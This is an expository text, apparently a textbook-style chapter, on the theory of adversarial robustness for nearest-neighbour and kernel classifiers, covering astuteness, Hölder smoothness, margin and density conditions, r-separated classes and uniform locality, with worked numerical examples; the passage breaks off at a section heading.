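# Smoothness, margin and locality assumptions in nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers under small input perturbations

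## Nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers, and what counts as a small perturbation

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, for example "benign" or "malignant" to a set of measurements on a tissue sample. Nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers label a new input mainly by using the points close to it in a training set, a collection of inputs that already have labels. Both families are decades old and simple enough that mathematicians can prove a good deal about them.

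Nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers work because inputs that lie close together usually have the same label. Where that fails, a small change to an input can change the prediction. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. How well these classifiers withstand such changes depends on how quickly labels change across the input space, how many inputs lie near the border between classes, and how much weight the classifier gives to distant training points.

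Here, an input x is a list of d numbers, where d is the dimension, and its label y is 0 or 1. The training set holds n labelled points drawn at random from the same distribution as the inputs the classifier later classifies.

### The classifiers

The k-nearest-neighbour rule (k-NN) finds the k training points closest to x and predicts 1 if at least half of their labels are 1. With k = 1, it copies the label of the closest point. The kernel average takes a weighted average of all the training labels, with weights K(distance/h), and predicts 1 if the result is at least 1/2. The kernel K is a function that shrinks as its argument grows, such as exp(−u²), so nearer points get more weight. The bandwidth h is the distance over which the weight falls off.

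Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, treat both rules as weight functions. A weight function gives each training point i a weight w_i(x) between 0 and 1. The weights at any x sum to 1 and may depend on the positions of the training points but not on their labels. The prediction is 1 when Σ w_i(x) y_i is at least 1/2. For k-NN, the weight is 1/k for each of the k nearest points and 0 for the rest. For the kernel average, it is K(‖x − x_i‖/h) divided by the sum of the same expression over all training points.

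A kernel machine is a different object, despite the shared name. It computes a score

f(x) = Σ α_i K(x, x_i),

where K(x, x_i) now measures the similarity of two inputs and each α_i is a coefficient that training has to find. With the labels recoded as −1 and +1, the sign of the score gives the prediction. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, set out the usual ways of fitting one. Training looks for the function that minimises a total loss on the training points plus a penalty on the function's RKHS norm, a measure of size that limits how fast the function can vary. A result known as the representer theorem guarantees that the best function has the form of the sum above. Kernel ridge regression uses the squared loss (y − f(x))². Kernel logistic regression uses log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). The support vector machine uses max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is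 zero once a point is far enough on the correct side.

The coefficients of a kernel machine depend on the labels, so kernel machines are not weight functions. In ridge regression, the coefficients α solve (K + λI)α = Y, where K is the table of similarities between training points, λ is the penalty strength and Y is the list of labels. Changing one label generally changes every coefficient.

In *Using the Equivalent Kernel to Understand Gaussian Process Regression*, Sollich and Williams (2004) wrote the ridge score as a sum of labels times weights that do not depend on the labels. These weights need not lie between 0 and 1. With training points at 0 and 1, the kernel exp(−(x − z)²/2) and λ = 0.1, the point at 1 has weight 0.69 at x = 2 and the point at 0 has weight −0.26, so a positive label at 0 lowers the score at x = 2. Sollich and Williams also showed that, with densely spaced data and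 a Gaussian kernel in one dimension, the weights approach the shape of sin(z)/z, which repeatedly falls below zero. Theorems about weight functions therefore do not carry over to ridge regression. For logistic regression and the support vector machine, the score is not even linear in the labels.

The benchmark for all these methods is the Bayes rule, which has the lowest possible error rate. It predicts label 1 when the regression function η(x), the probability that an input x has label 1, is at least 1/2. For a weight function, the weighted average of the labels is in effect an estimate of η(x). Its accuracy depends on Hölder smoothness, which limits how fast η changes, and on a margin condition, which limits how many inputs have η close to 1/2.

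### Small perturbations

An adversary takes a test input x with correct label y and moves it to some x′ at most a distance r away, where r is the perturbation radius. Most of the theory assumes a white-box setting, in which the adversary knows the training data and the classifier completely. Tampering with the training data is a separate question. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, class it as poisoning and class attacks that alter test inputs as evasion.

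The distance between two inputs depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared coordinate changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit allows an adversary to alter every coordinate a little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the norm and the radius as part of the robustness specification. The same radius allows different changes under each norm. In a 28 by 28 pixel image with brightness between 0 and 1, shifting every pixel by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ∞ size 0.03 and ℓ2 size 0.88. Yadav and colleagues use budgets of this order, training some of their comparison models against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and others against ℓ2 changes of 1.

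Whether a perturbation is small also depends on the units of the data. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, tested classifiers on three measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours. They replaced each measurement with its rank among the training cases, scaled from 0 to 1, and then allowed changes of up to 0.08. A change of 0.08 in one measurement moves a case past roughly 8% of the training cases. Judging whether that is medically small requires knowledge of tumours.

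The robustness radius of a classifier at x is the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. No perturbation shorter than this can change the prediction. A large robustness radius everywhere is too much to ask, since only a classifier that always gives the same answer has one, as Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) point out in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. They look instead at inputs drawn from the data distribution, and they require correct labels as well. Astuteness at radius r is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly under every perturbation up to r:

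astuteness = P( f(x′) = Y for every x′ within r of X ).

Adversarial risk is the probability that some allowed perturbation makes the classifier wrong, which equals one minus astuteness. At r = 0, astuteness is ordinary accuracy and adversarial risk is the error rate.

Other definitions are in use, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that none is universally agreed. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) sorts the main ones by whether they compare the prediction at the altered input with the prediction at the original input, the correct label of the original input, or the correct label of the altered input. Astuteness uses the second, so it assumes that a perturbation within r never changes the correct label. If r is too large for this to hold, a classifier that correctly labels an altered input can be counted as wrong.

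Astuteness is also hard to measure. Showing that an input is astute requires a certificate, a computed radius within which the prediction provably cannot change. Most experiments instead run an attack and count the inputs that survive. This gives an upper estimate of astuteness, because a better attack might have succeeded on some of them.

### Five points on a line

Suppose the training points are at 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8, with labels 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The 1-nearest-neighbour prediction changes halfway between adjacent points with different labels, which here means 3.5, 6 and 7.5.

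A test point at 2.4 has its nearest neighbour at 2 and gets label 0. The nearest change in prediction is at 3.5, so the point's robustness radius is 1.1. If its correct label is 0, the point is astute at r = 0.5.

A test point at 5.7 with correct label 1 has its nearest neighbour at 5, so the classifier labels it correctly. But the prediction changes at 6, which is 0.3 away. An adversary with r = 0.5 can move the test point to 6.1, where its nearest neighbour is the point at 7, which is labelled 0, so the classifier is accurate but not astute at 5.7.

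With k = 3, the three nearest neighbours of 5.7 are at 5, 7 and 8. Two of them vote for 1, and the prediction changes only at 5, so the robustness radius rises to 0.7 and the point becomes astute at r = 0.5. However, the training point at 5, which has label 1, now lies exactly on the boundary, and everything from 3.5 up to 5 has switched to label 0. The kernel average with K(u) = exp(−u²) and h = 1 behaves more like 1-NN here. At 5.7 it puts 77% of its weight on label 1, and its prediction changes near 6.01, which gives a robustness radius of about 0.31.

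### Why accuracy is a poor guide

An input counts towards astuteness only if it is classified correctly, so astuteness can't exceed accuracy, but it can be much lower. Suppose that η(x) = 0.95 everywhere, so that one label in twenty is a 0 and the zeros fall at random. The Bayes rule always predicts 1, and its astuteness is 0.95 at every radius. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule is right when the test label and its neighbour's label agree, which happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. But as the training set grows, a training point with label 0 turns up ever closer to any given input, and an adversary can change the prediction to 0 by moving the input next to that point. Accuracy stays around 90% while astuteness falls to zero. Wang and colleagues proved more generally that, for any fixed k, the robustness radius of k-NN shrinks to zero as n grows at points where η is continuous and strictly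 between 0 and 1, and where the inputs have a density.

The most accurate classifier can also have low astuteness. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe inputs distributed uniformly over an interval, where η alternates between values above and below 1/2 so rapidly that every input has points of both kinds within distance r. The Bayes rule changes its prediction each time η crosses 1/2, so its astuteness is zero, while a classifier that always predicts 1 has astuteness 1/2.

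### Worst-case change and random noise

Good performance on noisy inputs is weak evidence of astuteness, because random noise mostly moves inputs in harmless directions. In the one-dimensional example above, noise that moves 5.7 by 0.5 either way flips the prediction half the time, while an adversary always picks the direction that flips it. The gap is far larger in high dimensions. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance ρ from x, a step straight towards it needs length ρ. In d dimensions, a step in a random direction covers only about 1/√d of its length towards the boundary, so it must be about √d times as long. For a 28 by 28 image, which has 784 pixels, that is a factor of 28.

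Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for flat boundaries and for curved ones with small enough curvature. The curvature condition becomes stricter as the dimension grows. The boundary of a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier consists of flat pieces meeting at corners, so it does not generally satisfy the condition. Their theorem also covers an adversary restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions, who needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the smallest unrestricted one. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation needs to be only about 10 times larger.

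In *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2020) calculated how much random noise increases the error of k-NN. They moved each test input to a random point at distance ω and assumed that η is smooth and crosses 1/2 with a nonzero slope. The extra error is proportional to ω²/d. Noise only matters for inputs near the boundary, where η is close to 1/2. Even the Bayes rule is wrong almost half the time there, so a flipped prediction adds little to the expected error.

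An adversary who knows the correct label can do much more harm than random noise. Zhang and colleagues observe that when a classifier assigns both labels to points within distance r of an input, the adversary can force an error whichever label is correct. If the boundary is a smooth surface, the share of such inputs grows in proportion to r, which is far more than r² for small r. Xing and colleagues found that one particular non-random corruption does harm of the same order as random noise, with a larger constant, but a fully informed adversary can do more.

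### Where fragility comes from

Wang and colleagues suggest that fragility may come from the distribution of the data, too few training samples, or the training algorithm. They compare these to the bias, variance and algorithmic effects in the standard analysis of error.

A classifier's fragility is due to the distribution if it would persist even with unlimited data. If many inputs lie within r of the place where η crosses 1/2, a method that converges to the Bayes rule ends up with a decision boundary close to those inputs. When the classes are r-separated, meaning that inputs with different labels are always more than 2r apart, some classifier is astute everywhere.

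With too few training points, a classifier can put the boundary in the wrong place. The five-point example has no training points between 2 and 5, so 1-NN changes its prediction at the midpoint, 3.5. If the labels really change at 4.8, an input at 3.4 is 1.4 away from the true change but has a robustness radius of only 0.1. More training points in the gap would fix this.

The algorithm matters because two methods can draw different boundaries from the same data, as 1-NN and 3-NN do around 5.7.

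The division is not sharp. Wang and colleagues define a training procedure's distributional robustness as the limit, as the training set size n grows, of the share of inputs with robustness radius at least r. In the example with one label in twenty equal to 0, that limit is zero for 1-NN, so the fragility counts as distributional. Yet the Bayes rule for the same distribution is perfectly robust, and k-NN approaches the same robustness if k grows fast enough with n.

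## The smoothness, margin and density assumptions behind the accuracy guarantees

Classical theory judges a classifier on unperturbed inputs by its excess risk, the amount by which its error rate exceeds that of the Bayes rule. At an input where the two disagree, the classifier's chance of error is higher by |2η(x) − 1|, so

excess risk = E[ |2η(X) − 1| × 1{the classifier and the Bayes rule disagree at X} ].

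Accuracy guarantees bound how often a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier and how much those disagreements increase its error. In a two-class problem, let η be the probability that a given point has label 1. A disagreement at that point raises the probability of error there by 0.8 if η = 0.9, but by only 0.02 if η = 0.51.

### Locality

One kind of guarantee needs no assumption about the data at all. Stone proved in 1977 that a weight function is consistent, meaning that its error rate approaches that of the Bayes rule as n grows, for every distribution, if it satisfies three conditions. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri restate them. In plain words:

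- For any nonnegative function, the expected weighted average over the training points is at most a constant times the function's ordinary average. This prevents a few training points from dominating the predictions over much of the input space.
- For any fixed distance a, the total weight on training points farther than a from the test input tends to zero on average.
- The largest weight on any single training point tends to zero on average.

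In k-NN, k must grow with n so that every weight becomes small, but more slowly than n so that the neighbours converge to the test input. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule puts all its weight on one point, so noise in that point's label never averages out. Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that its error rate tends to the average of 2η(1 − η), which is at most 2R*(1 − R*), where R* is the Bayes error rate. If R* is 0.1, this limit can be as high as 0.18.

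Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, extended the consistency of k-NN from Euclidean space to any metric space where the average of a bounded function over a shrinking ball converges to the function's value at the centre, for almost every centre. A rate of convergence requires assumptions about η and about where the inputs lie, because consistency alone does not imply any particular rate.

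### Hölder smoothness

For β up to 1, η is Hölder smooth with exponent β and constant L if

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖^β for all x and x′.

If L = 1 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, their values of η can differ by at most 0.01 when β = 1 and by at most 0.1 when β = 1/2. For β above 1, η must have m continuous derivatives, where m is the largest integer strictly below β, and must stay within L‖x − x′‖^β of its Taylor polynomial of degree m.

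Smoothness limits the error from using neighbours in place of the test input x. If the rule gives weight only to training points within distance h of x, their weighted average of η differs from η(x) by at most L h^β. Averaging m random labels adds an error of order 1/√m. A ball of radius h holds roughly n h^d training points, so a larger h reduces this second error but increases the first. The two balance when h is proportional to n^(−1/(2β+d)), which leaves an error in η of order n^(−β/(2β+d)). With 10,000 training points, β = 1 and all constants set to 1, h is 0.046 in one dimension. In ten dimensions, h is 0.46, almost half the width of the unit cube, and the error in η is also 0.46.

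A plain average can't take full advantage of β above 1. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, instead fit a polynomial to the labels around x, giving nearer points more weight, and use its value at x to estimate η(x). The polynomial's degree is the largest integer strictly below β, so for β up to 1 it is zero and the method reduces to the kernel average, apart from a safeguard where data are scarce. At higher degrees, some labels can have negative weights in the estimate, and the method is no longer a weight function.

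A single β is also a crude description of η when η is rough in one coordinate and smooth in another. Zhang and colleagues give each coordinate its own exponent. For unperturbed inputs, the harmonic mean of the exponents replaces β in the optimal rate. For example, exponents of 1 and 1/2 give the same optimal rate as β = 2/3.

### Smoothness measured by probability mass

Hölder smoothness is an awkward fit for k-NN, because k-NN has no fixed h. Suppose 90% of the inputs are spread evenly over [0, 0.1] and the rest evenly over [0.1, 1], and let k be 1% of n. In the crowded part the k nearest neighbours lie within about 0.0006 of the test input, and in the sparse part within about 0.045. In both places they fill a ball that holds about k/n of the probability. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta therefore replace distance with probability mass:

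|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L μ(B)^s,

where B is the open ball centred at x that reaches out to x′, and μ(B) is the probability that an input falls in it. (They write α for the exponent s and β for the margin exponent, the reverse of Audibert and Tsybakov's letters.)

This condition allows η to change quickly over short distances where data are dense, and it also makes sense for discrete distributions. If the inputs have a density bounded away from zero, a ball of radius ρ has mass of at least order ρ^d. If η is also Hölder smooth with exponent β, then for balls inside the support (the set where inputs occur), the average of η over a ball satisfies the mass version of the condition with s = β/d, which is all their proofs need.

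Chaudhuri and Dasgupta also define an effective boundary, where k-NN is likely to disagree with the Bayes rule. An input belongs to this boundary if some ball around it, with mass up to about k/n, has an average η that is not on the correct side of 1/2 by at least about 1/√k. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the share of inputs on which k-NN disagrees with the Bayes rule is at most δ plus the mass of the effective boundary.

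For η(x) = 1/2 + (x − 1/2)/2 with inputs uniform on [0, 1], n = 10,000, k = 400 and δ = 0.05, the formulas require clearance of 0.096. The effective boundary therefore runs from 0.308 to 0.692, and the bound on disagreement is 43%. That bound is high, but most of these disagreements add little error. The same calculation limits the excess risk to about 0.06, on top of a Bayes error rate of 0.375.

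Probability mass is a suitable measure for analysing k-NN's accuracy, but not its robustness to an adversary who can move inputs by up to a fixed distance r. Dividing every input by 10 changes neither k-NN's accuracy nor the mass condition, but it lets the adversary move an input ten times as far relative to the distances between data points.

### The margin condition

Smoothness limits the error in the estimate of η. Whether that error changes a prediction depends on the probability margin |η(x) − 1/2|. The margin condition with exponent α is

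P( |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t ) ≤ C t^α for all t > 0.

A larger α means that fewer inputs have nearly even odds. With inputs uniform on [0, 1], three examples show the range:

- **A straight crossing.** For η(x) = 1/2 + (x − 1/2)/2, the margin is at most t when x is within 2t of 1/2. That has probability 4t, so α = 1 and C = 4.
- **A flat crossing.** Zhang and colleagues use the signed quadratic η(x) = 1/2 + (2x − 1)|2x − 1|/4 in a simulation. Its margin is at most t when x is within √t of 1/2, which has probability 2√t, so α = 1/2 and C = 2.
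- **A jump.** Let η be 0.2 to the left of 1/2 and 0.8 from there on. No input has a margin below 0.3, so the condition holds for every α, with C = 0.3^(−α).

At t = 0.01, the share of inputs with nearly even odds is 4% for the straight crossing, 20% for the flat one and zero for the jump.

Audibert and Tsybakov exclude inputs with η exactly 1/2 from the margin condition, since either label is equally good there. This is harmless for accuracy without an attack, but not under attack, because an adversary can force an error at any input it can perturb to get either label from the classifier. Zhang and colleagues include the inputs with η = 1/2, as does the formula above.

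To see how the margin condition helps, suppose an estimate of η is off by at most ε everywhere. Its prediction can differ from the Bayes rule only where the margin is at most ε. Under the margin condition, the share of such inputs is at most Cε^α. Each disagreement raises the error probability at that input by at most 2ε, so the excess risk is at most 2Cε^(1+α). Without the margin condition, the bound would be 2ε.

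### The Audibert–Tsybakov rate

Substituting the estimation error n^(−β/(2β+d)) for ε gives the central result of Audibert and Tsybakov. Under Hölder smoothness, the margin condition and a density condition, the excess risk is at most a constant times

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

Here n is the number of training points, d the dimension, β the smoothness of η and α the margin exponent. The substitution is a shortcut, because requiring the estimate to be accurate at every input simultaneously adds a logarithmic factor. Their proof avoids this factor by bounding the probability of a large error at each input separately.

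Chaudhuri and Dasgupta proved that k-NN achieves a rate of n^(−s(1+α)/(2s+1)) under their own smoothness condition, with k proportional to n^(2s/(2s+1)). Setting s = β/d gives the same rate as before, n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)). The table sets the constant factor to 1, so the values in its fifth column show only approximate size.

| d | β | α | Exponent of 1/n | Rate at n = 10,000 | Growth in n for a tenfold cut |
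|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.046 | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.010 | 100 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.002 | 32 times |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.010 | 100 times |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1/12 | 0.46 | 10¹² times |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.22 | 10⁶ times |

A good margin helps in every dimension, but classification in ten dimensions is still hard. Audibert and Tsybakov showed that when αβ ≤ d, no classifier has a better worst-case rate over all distributions satisfying the assumptions.

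If αβ is greater than β + d, the formula gives rates faster than 1/n, which earlier work had conjectured to be impossible. These rates occur only for peculiar distributions. If η crosses 1/2, its smoothness limits how large the margin exponent can be. For β up to 1, every input within distance ρ of the crossing has a margin of at most Lρ^β. The probability of those inputs is at least of order ρ, but the margin condition requires it to be at most C(Lρ^β)^α. Both bounds can hold as ρ approaches 0 only if αβ ≤ 1.

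More generally, Audibert and Tsybakov state that η cannot cross 1/2 inside the support when α·min(1, β) > 1. It can still touch 1/2 without crossing, as η(x) = 1/2 − c‖x‖² does at the origin. Zhang and colleagues point out that when η never crosses 1/2, a constant classifier matches the Bayes error rate at every perturbation radius. The fastest accuracy rates therefore apply to problems where perturbations need not raise the error above the Bayes rate.

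A jump in η avoids this conflict if no inputs fall in a corridor between the classes. Then η can pass smoothly from 0.2 to 0.8 within the corridor, and the excess risk falls exponentially in n. The constants still affect how large n must be for the bound to be useful. For margins above 0.3, s = 1 and L = 2, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's bound on the disagreement probability is about 2exp(−0.00084n), which is 0.86 at n = 1,000 and 0.0004 at n = 10,000.

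### Strong density

The rate also depends on having training points near every test input. The strong density condition requires the input density to lie between two positive constants everywhere on a bounded support. The support must also contain at least a fixed fraction of every small ball centred in it, which rules out thin spikes. Every such ball of radius h then contains on the order of n h^d training points.

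Without the lower limit on the density, some test inputs fall in regions with few training points, where local estimates are poor. The best possible rate slows to n^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d)). For d = β = α = 1, the rate is n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−2/3). Audibert and Tsybakov reached the slower rate with a different kind of method, which searches a grid of candidate functions η for the one with the fewest training errors.

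*Classification with the nearest neighbor rule in general finite dimensional spaces* (2014) establishes the optimal rate for k-NN on bounded supports. It also shows that uniform rates are impossible on unbounded supports without an assumption about the tails of the distribution.

### Two meanings of margin

The margin condition concerns probabilities, but when an adversary moves inputs, the relevant quantity is the geometric margin, which is the distance from an input to either the decision boundary or the points of a different class. *Online nearest neighbor classification* (2023) uses the distance to points of a different class.

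The geometric and probability margins can differ widely. At x = 0.7, all three examples on [0, 1] have a geometric margin of 0.2 from the Bayes boundary, but their probability margins are 0.1 for the straight crossing, 0.04 for the flat one and 0.3 for the jump. An input at 0.51 in the jump example also has a probability margin of 0.3, but an adversary can change the Bayes prediction by moving it slightly more than 0.01.

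Hölder smoothness connects the two. For β up to 1, a move of length r changes η by at most L r^β. If |η(x) − 1/2| exceeds L r^β, then η stays on the same side of 1/2 throughout the ball of radius r, and no move of that length crosses the Bayes boundary. Put the other way round, the Bayes rule's robustness radius at x is at least

( |η(x) − 1/2| / L )^(1/β).

With L = 1 and a probability margin of 0.2, the safe distance is 0.2 for β = 1 and 0.04 for β = 1/2. With a margin of 0.05, these distances fall to 0.05 and 0.0025, respectively. Exponents above 1 do not improve the dependence on r, because even a very smooth η can change in proportion to distance.

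The Bayes rule can therefore be flipped only at inputs whose probability margin is at most L r^β. By the margin condition, their share is at most

C (L r^β)^α = C L^α r^(αβ).

This bounds the Bayes rule's boundary susceptibility, the probability that the rule gives both labels within distance r of a random input. Zhang and colleagues use the same argument in one of their proofs about rates under attack.

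The straight crossing has L = 1/2, C = 4 and α = β = 1, so the bound is 2r, which equals the share of inputs within r of the boundary. For the flat crossing, L = 1 and the bound is 2√r, while the true share is still 2r. At r = 0.01, the bound is 20% and the true share is 2%. The bound is loose because η is nearly flat around 1/2 and reaches its steepest slope only at the ends of the interval.

The bound is exact for another η with the same constants. This η zigzags between 0.49 and 0.51 with slope ±1 from x = 0.4 to x = 0.6, crossing 1/2 ten times, and falls from 0.49 at the same rate on either side of that interval. Every input in the zigzag lies within 0.01 of a crossing, so an adversary with r = 0.01 can flip the Bayes rule on 20% of inputs. A classifier that always predicts 0 cannot be flipped, and its error rate is only 0.001 higher than that of the Bayes rule. Smoothness and margin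 exponents do not determine how often η crosses 1/2, and the number of crossings can affect accuracy far more under attack than without one.

### Average error and the worst point in a ball

The r^(αβ) bound applies to the Bayes rule, but a classifier trained on data can have almost the same error rate and be far easier to attack. For example, if the Bayes rule on [0, 1] always predicts 1, a classifier could match it except in 1,000 evenly spaced intervals, each one millionth wide. The two disagree on 0.1% of inputs, so the excess risk is at most 0.001. But the intervals are only 0.001 apart, so an adversary with r = 0.0005 can move any input into one, and the classifier's astuteness at that radius is zero.

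Excess risk is an average over inputs drawn from the data distribution, so such pockets barely affect it. Xing and colleagues extended the accuracy rate to perturbed inputs, but Zhang and colleagues note that the perturbations in that analysis do not depend on the fitted classifier. The analysis therefore does not cover an adversary who looks for the classifier's mistakes.

Part of the gap closes if the estimate of η is uniformly accurate, meaning within ε of the truth at every point of the support. If an input's probability margin then exceeds ε + L r^β, the classifier gives the Bayes label to every point of the support within r of it, so an adversary who stays in the support can flip at most a share C(ε + L r^β)^α of inputs. For the straight crossing with ε = r = 0.05, this bound is 30%, compared with 10% for the Bayes rule itself. Under the strong density condition, suitable local polynomial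 estimates reach this uniform accuracy, with ε of order (log n / n)^(β/(2β+d)).

An adversary can also move an input outside the support, where there are no training points and η is undefined. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri illustrate the danger with a distribution that has only two inputs: −1, with label 0 and probability 0.1, and 1, with label 1 and probability 0.9. The kernel in their example levels off at 0.96 instead of falling towards zero, so the rule would mislabel even the input at −1. Their point does hold for the kernel K(u) = 1/(1 + u²), which labels both inputs correctly as n grows and h shrinks. Between the inputs, however small h is, the weights of the two groups of training points still depend on the ratio of their distances. At −0.5, the group at 1 is three times as far away as the group at −1, so each of its points has a ninth of the weight. It also has nine times as many points,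 so the prediction changes there.

An adversary with r = 0.6 can thus change the predicted label of the input at −1, although the classes are 2 apart and a boundary at 0 would still classify that input correctly after any move shorter than 1. Stone's conditions do not exclude this, because they constrain the weights only at inputs drawn from the distribution. Uniform locality excludes it by requiring distant training points to lose their weight throughout a ball around the input.

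## When the classes are separated by a gap

The guarantees become much stronger when the distribution is r-separated, meaning that any two inputs with different labels are more than 2r apart. Each input then determines its label, so η is 0 or 1 at every input that can occur, and the Bayes rule makes no errors. Many standard data models do not meet this condition. It fails when both labels can occur at the same input, and it fails for two Gaussian classes, however far apart their means are, because each Gaussian spreads over the whole space.

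Without a gap of this size, no classifier can protect every input. If two inputs with different labels are at most 2r apart, an adversary can move either one to their midpoint, and a classifier gives that point only one label. The gap is also enough. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that every r-separated distribution has a classifier with astuteness 1 at radius r.

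### The classifier that a gap makes possible

Yang and colleagues give each class j the score

s_j(x) = dist(x, class j) / r,

where dist(x, class j) is the distance from x to the nearest place where class j occurs. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. The proof has three steps:

1. By the triangle inequality, moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any class by at most t, so each score changes by at most t/r. Such a function is 1/r-Lipschitz, which is Hölder smoothness with β = 1 and L = 1/r.
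2. An input with label y lies in class y, so s_y = 0. Every other class is more than 2r away and has a score above 2.
3. A move of length r or less raises s_y to at most 1 and lowers the other scores by at most 1, which leaves them above 1. Class y still has the lowest score.

Suppose label 0 occurs on [0, 0.3] and label 1 on [0.7, 1], and let r = 0.15. The input at 0.3 has a score of 0 for label 0 and 2.67 for label 1. An adversary can move it as far as 0.45, where the scores are 1 and 1.67, so the prediction does not change.

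Yang and colleagues allow classes to be exactly 2r apart, so a point midway between two classes can be equally close to both. Except for such ties, the proof works for any number of classes and any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. This includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞, although the same data will have a different r in each.

With two classes, a single function is enough:

f(x) = ( dist(x, class 0) − dist(x, class 1) ) / 2r.

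The function f is above 1 on class 1 and below −1 on class 0, and a move of length r changes it by at most 1, so its sign stays correct. It also links the gap to the smoothness of η. Since η is undefined inside the gap, we can choose its values there. Setting η = 1/2 + f/2, cut off at 0 and 1, gives β = 1, L = 1/(2r) and a probability margin of 1/2 at every input. The earlier formula for the Bayes rule's robustness radius, (|η − 1/2|/L)^(1/β), then gives exactly r.

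### From known classes to training points

Nobody can compute these scores in practice, because they depend on where each class can occur. Replacing each class with its training points turns the rule into 1-NN.

Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, had reached the same function from another direction. They looked for a function that is at least 1 at every training point with label 1, at most −1 at every training point with label 0, and otherwise as flat as possible. Let D be the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. The function has to change by 2 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2/D. The function

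( dist(x, label-0 points) − dist(x, label-1 points) ) / D

achieves this minimum, and its sign is the 1-NN prediction. Since its size is at least 1 at each training point and it changes by at most 2/D per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero within D/2 of any of them. The 1-NN boundary therefore stays at least D/2 away from every training point. A classifier that labels all of them correctly can't do better for the closest pair, because it must change its prediction somewhere between the two.

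That guarantee covers only the training points. For a new input, the safe perturbation size depends on ρ, the distance to the nearest training point of its own class. After a move of length a, that training point is at most ρ + a away, while every training point of another class is more than 2r − a away. The 1-NN prediction stays correct for every a up to r − ρ/2. With r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.02, the input is safe up to 0.14. If ρ is more than 2r, the gap does not guarantee the right label even for the unperturbed input.

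Prach and Lampert (2024) show in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* how many training points are enough when inputs lie in the unit cube and some classifier is always correct under ℓ∞ changes up to δ. With at least 37⌈1/δ⌉^d training points, where d is the dimension, 1-NN has an astuteness of at least 99% at radius δ/2, averaged over training sets. The number comes from dividing the cube into ⌈1/δ⌉^d cells with sides no longer than δ. A training point in the same cell as a new input is at most δ away, and with this many points, fewer than 1% of new inputs on average land in a cell without one. For δ = 0.1 in two dimensions, 3,700 points are enough, but the number grows exponentially with the dimension.

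A gap does not rule out that kind of growth for other methods either. Prach and Lampert built a family of problems in which all but one of the coordinates are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is +δ or −δ according to the label, for a very small δ. Differently labelled inputs are more than 2 apart in ℓ2 distance, and a classifier that uses the sign of the last coordinate is always right. But an adversary with radius δ can set that coordinate to zero. The label can then be recovered only from the arbitrary rule, and the training set gives no information about the rule for combinations it does not contain. In 21 dimensions there are about a million combinations, so with 10,000 training points any learning method's robust accuracy, averaged over the family, is below 51%.

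This family is so hard because its rule is arbitrary. For well-separated data that a linear classifier can handle, the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes a result in which robust accuracy does not depend on the dimension and learning does not need a large training set.

### Uniform locality

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri asked which weight functions approach astuteness 1 on r-separated data as n grows. Their answer strengthens Stone's second condition, under which the weight on distant training points must vanish at a random input X. They require it to vanish at every point of a ball around X. For any distances a < b,

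E[ max over x′ within a of X of Σ w_i(x′) 1{‖x_i − x′‖ > b} ] → 0 as n → ∞.

The sum is the total weight on training points farther than b from x′, and the maximum is its value at the worst x′ for the classifier. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that a weight function satisfying this condition on an r-separated distribution is r-consistent on that distribution. The best possible astuteness is 1, so the rule's astuteness tends to 1 at any radius slightly below r.

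In the core of the proof, an adversary moves an input with label 1 by at most r − γ, for some small γ. Every training point with label 0 was more than 2r from the original input, so it is more than r + γ from the new position. By uniform locality with a = r − γ and b = r, the total weight on these points tends to zero. Once that weight is below 1/2, the classifier predicts label 1.

The condition concerns an average over inputs, but the proof requires nearly every input to be safe at the same time. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri cover almost all of the distribution with finitely many small balls, each with positive probability. If an adversary could reach a bad position from one input in a ball, a slightly longer move would reach it from every input in that ball, and the average could not tend to zero. Allowing for the longer move slightly reduces the radius, which is one reason for the "slightly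 below r" in the definition of r-consistency.

Stone's other two conditions are not needed here. They limit the effect of label noise and of a few influential training points on the average, but here all training points near an input share its label, so it does not matter how the weight is divided among them.

### Why k-nearest neighbours passes

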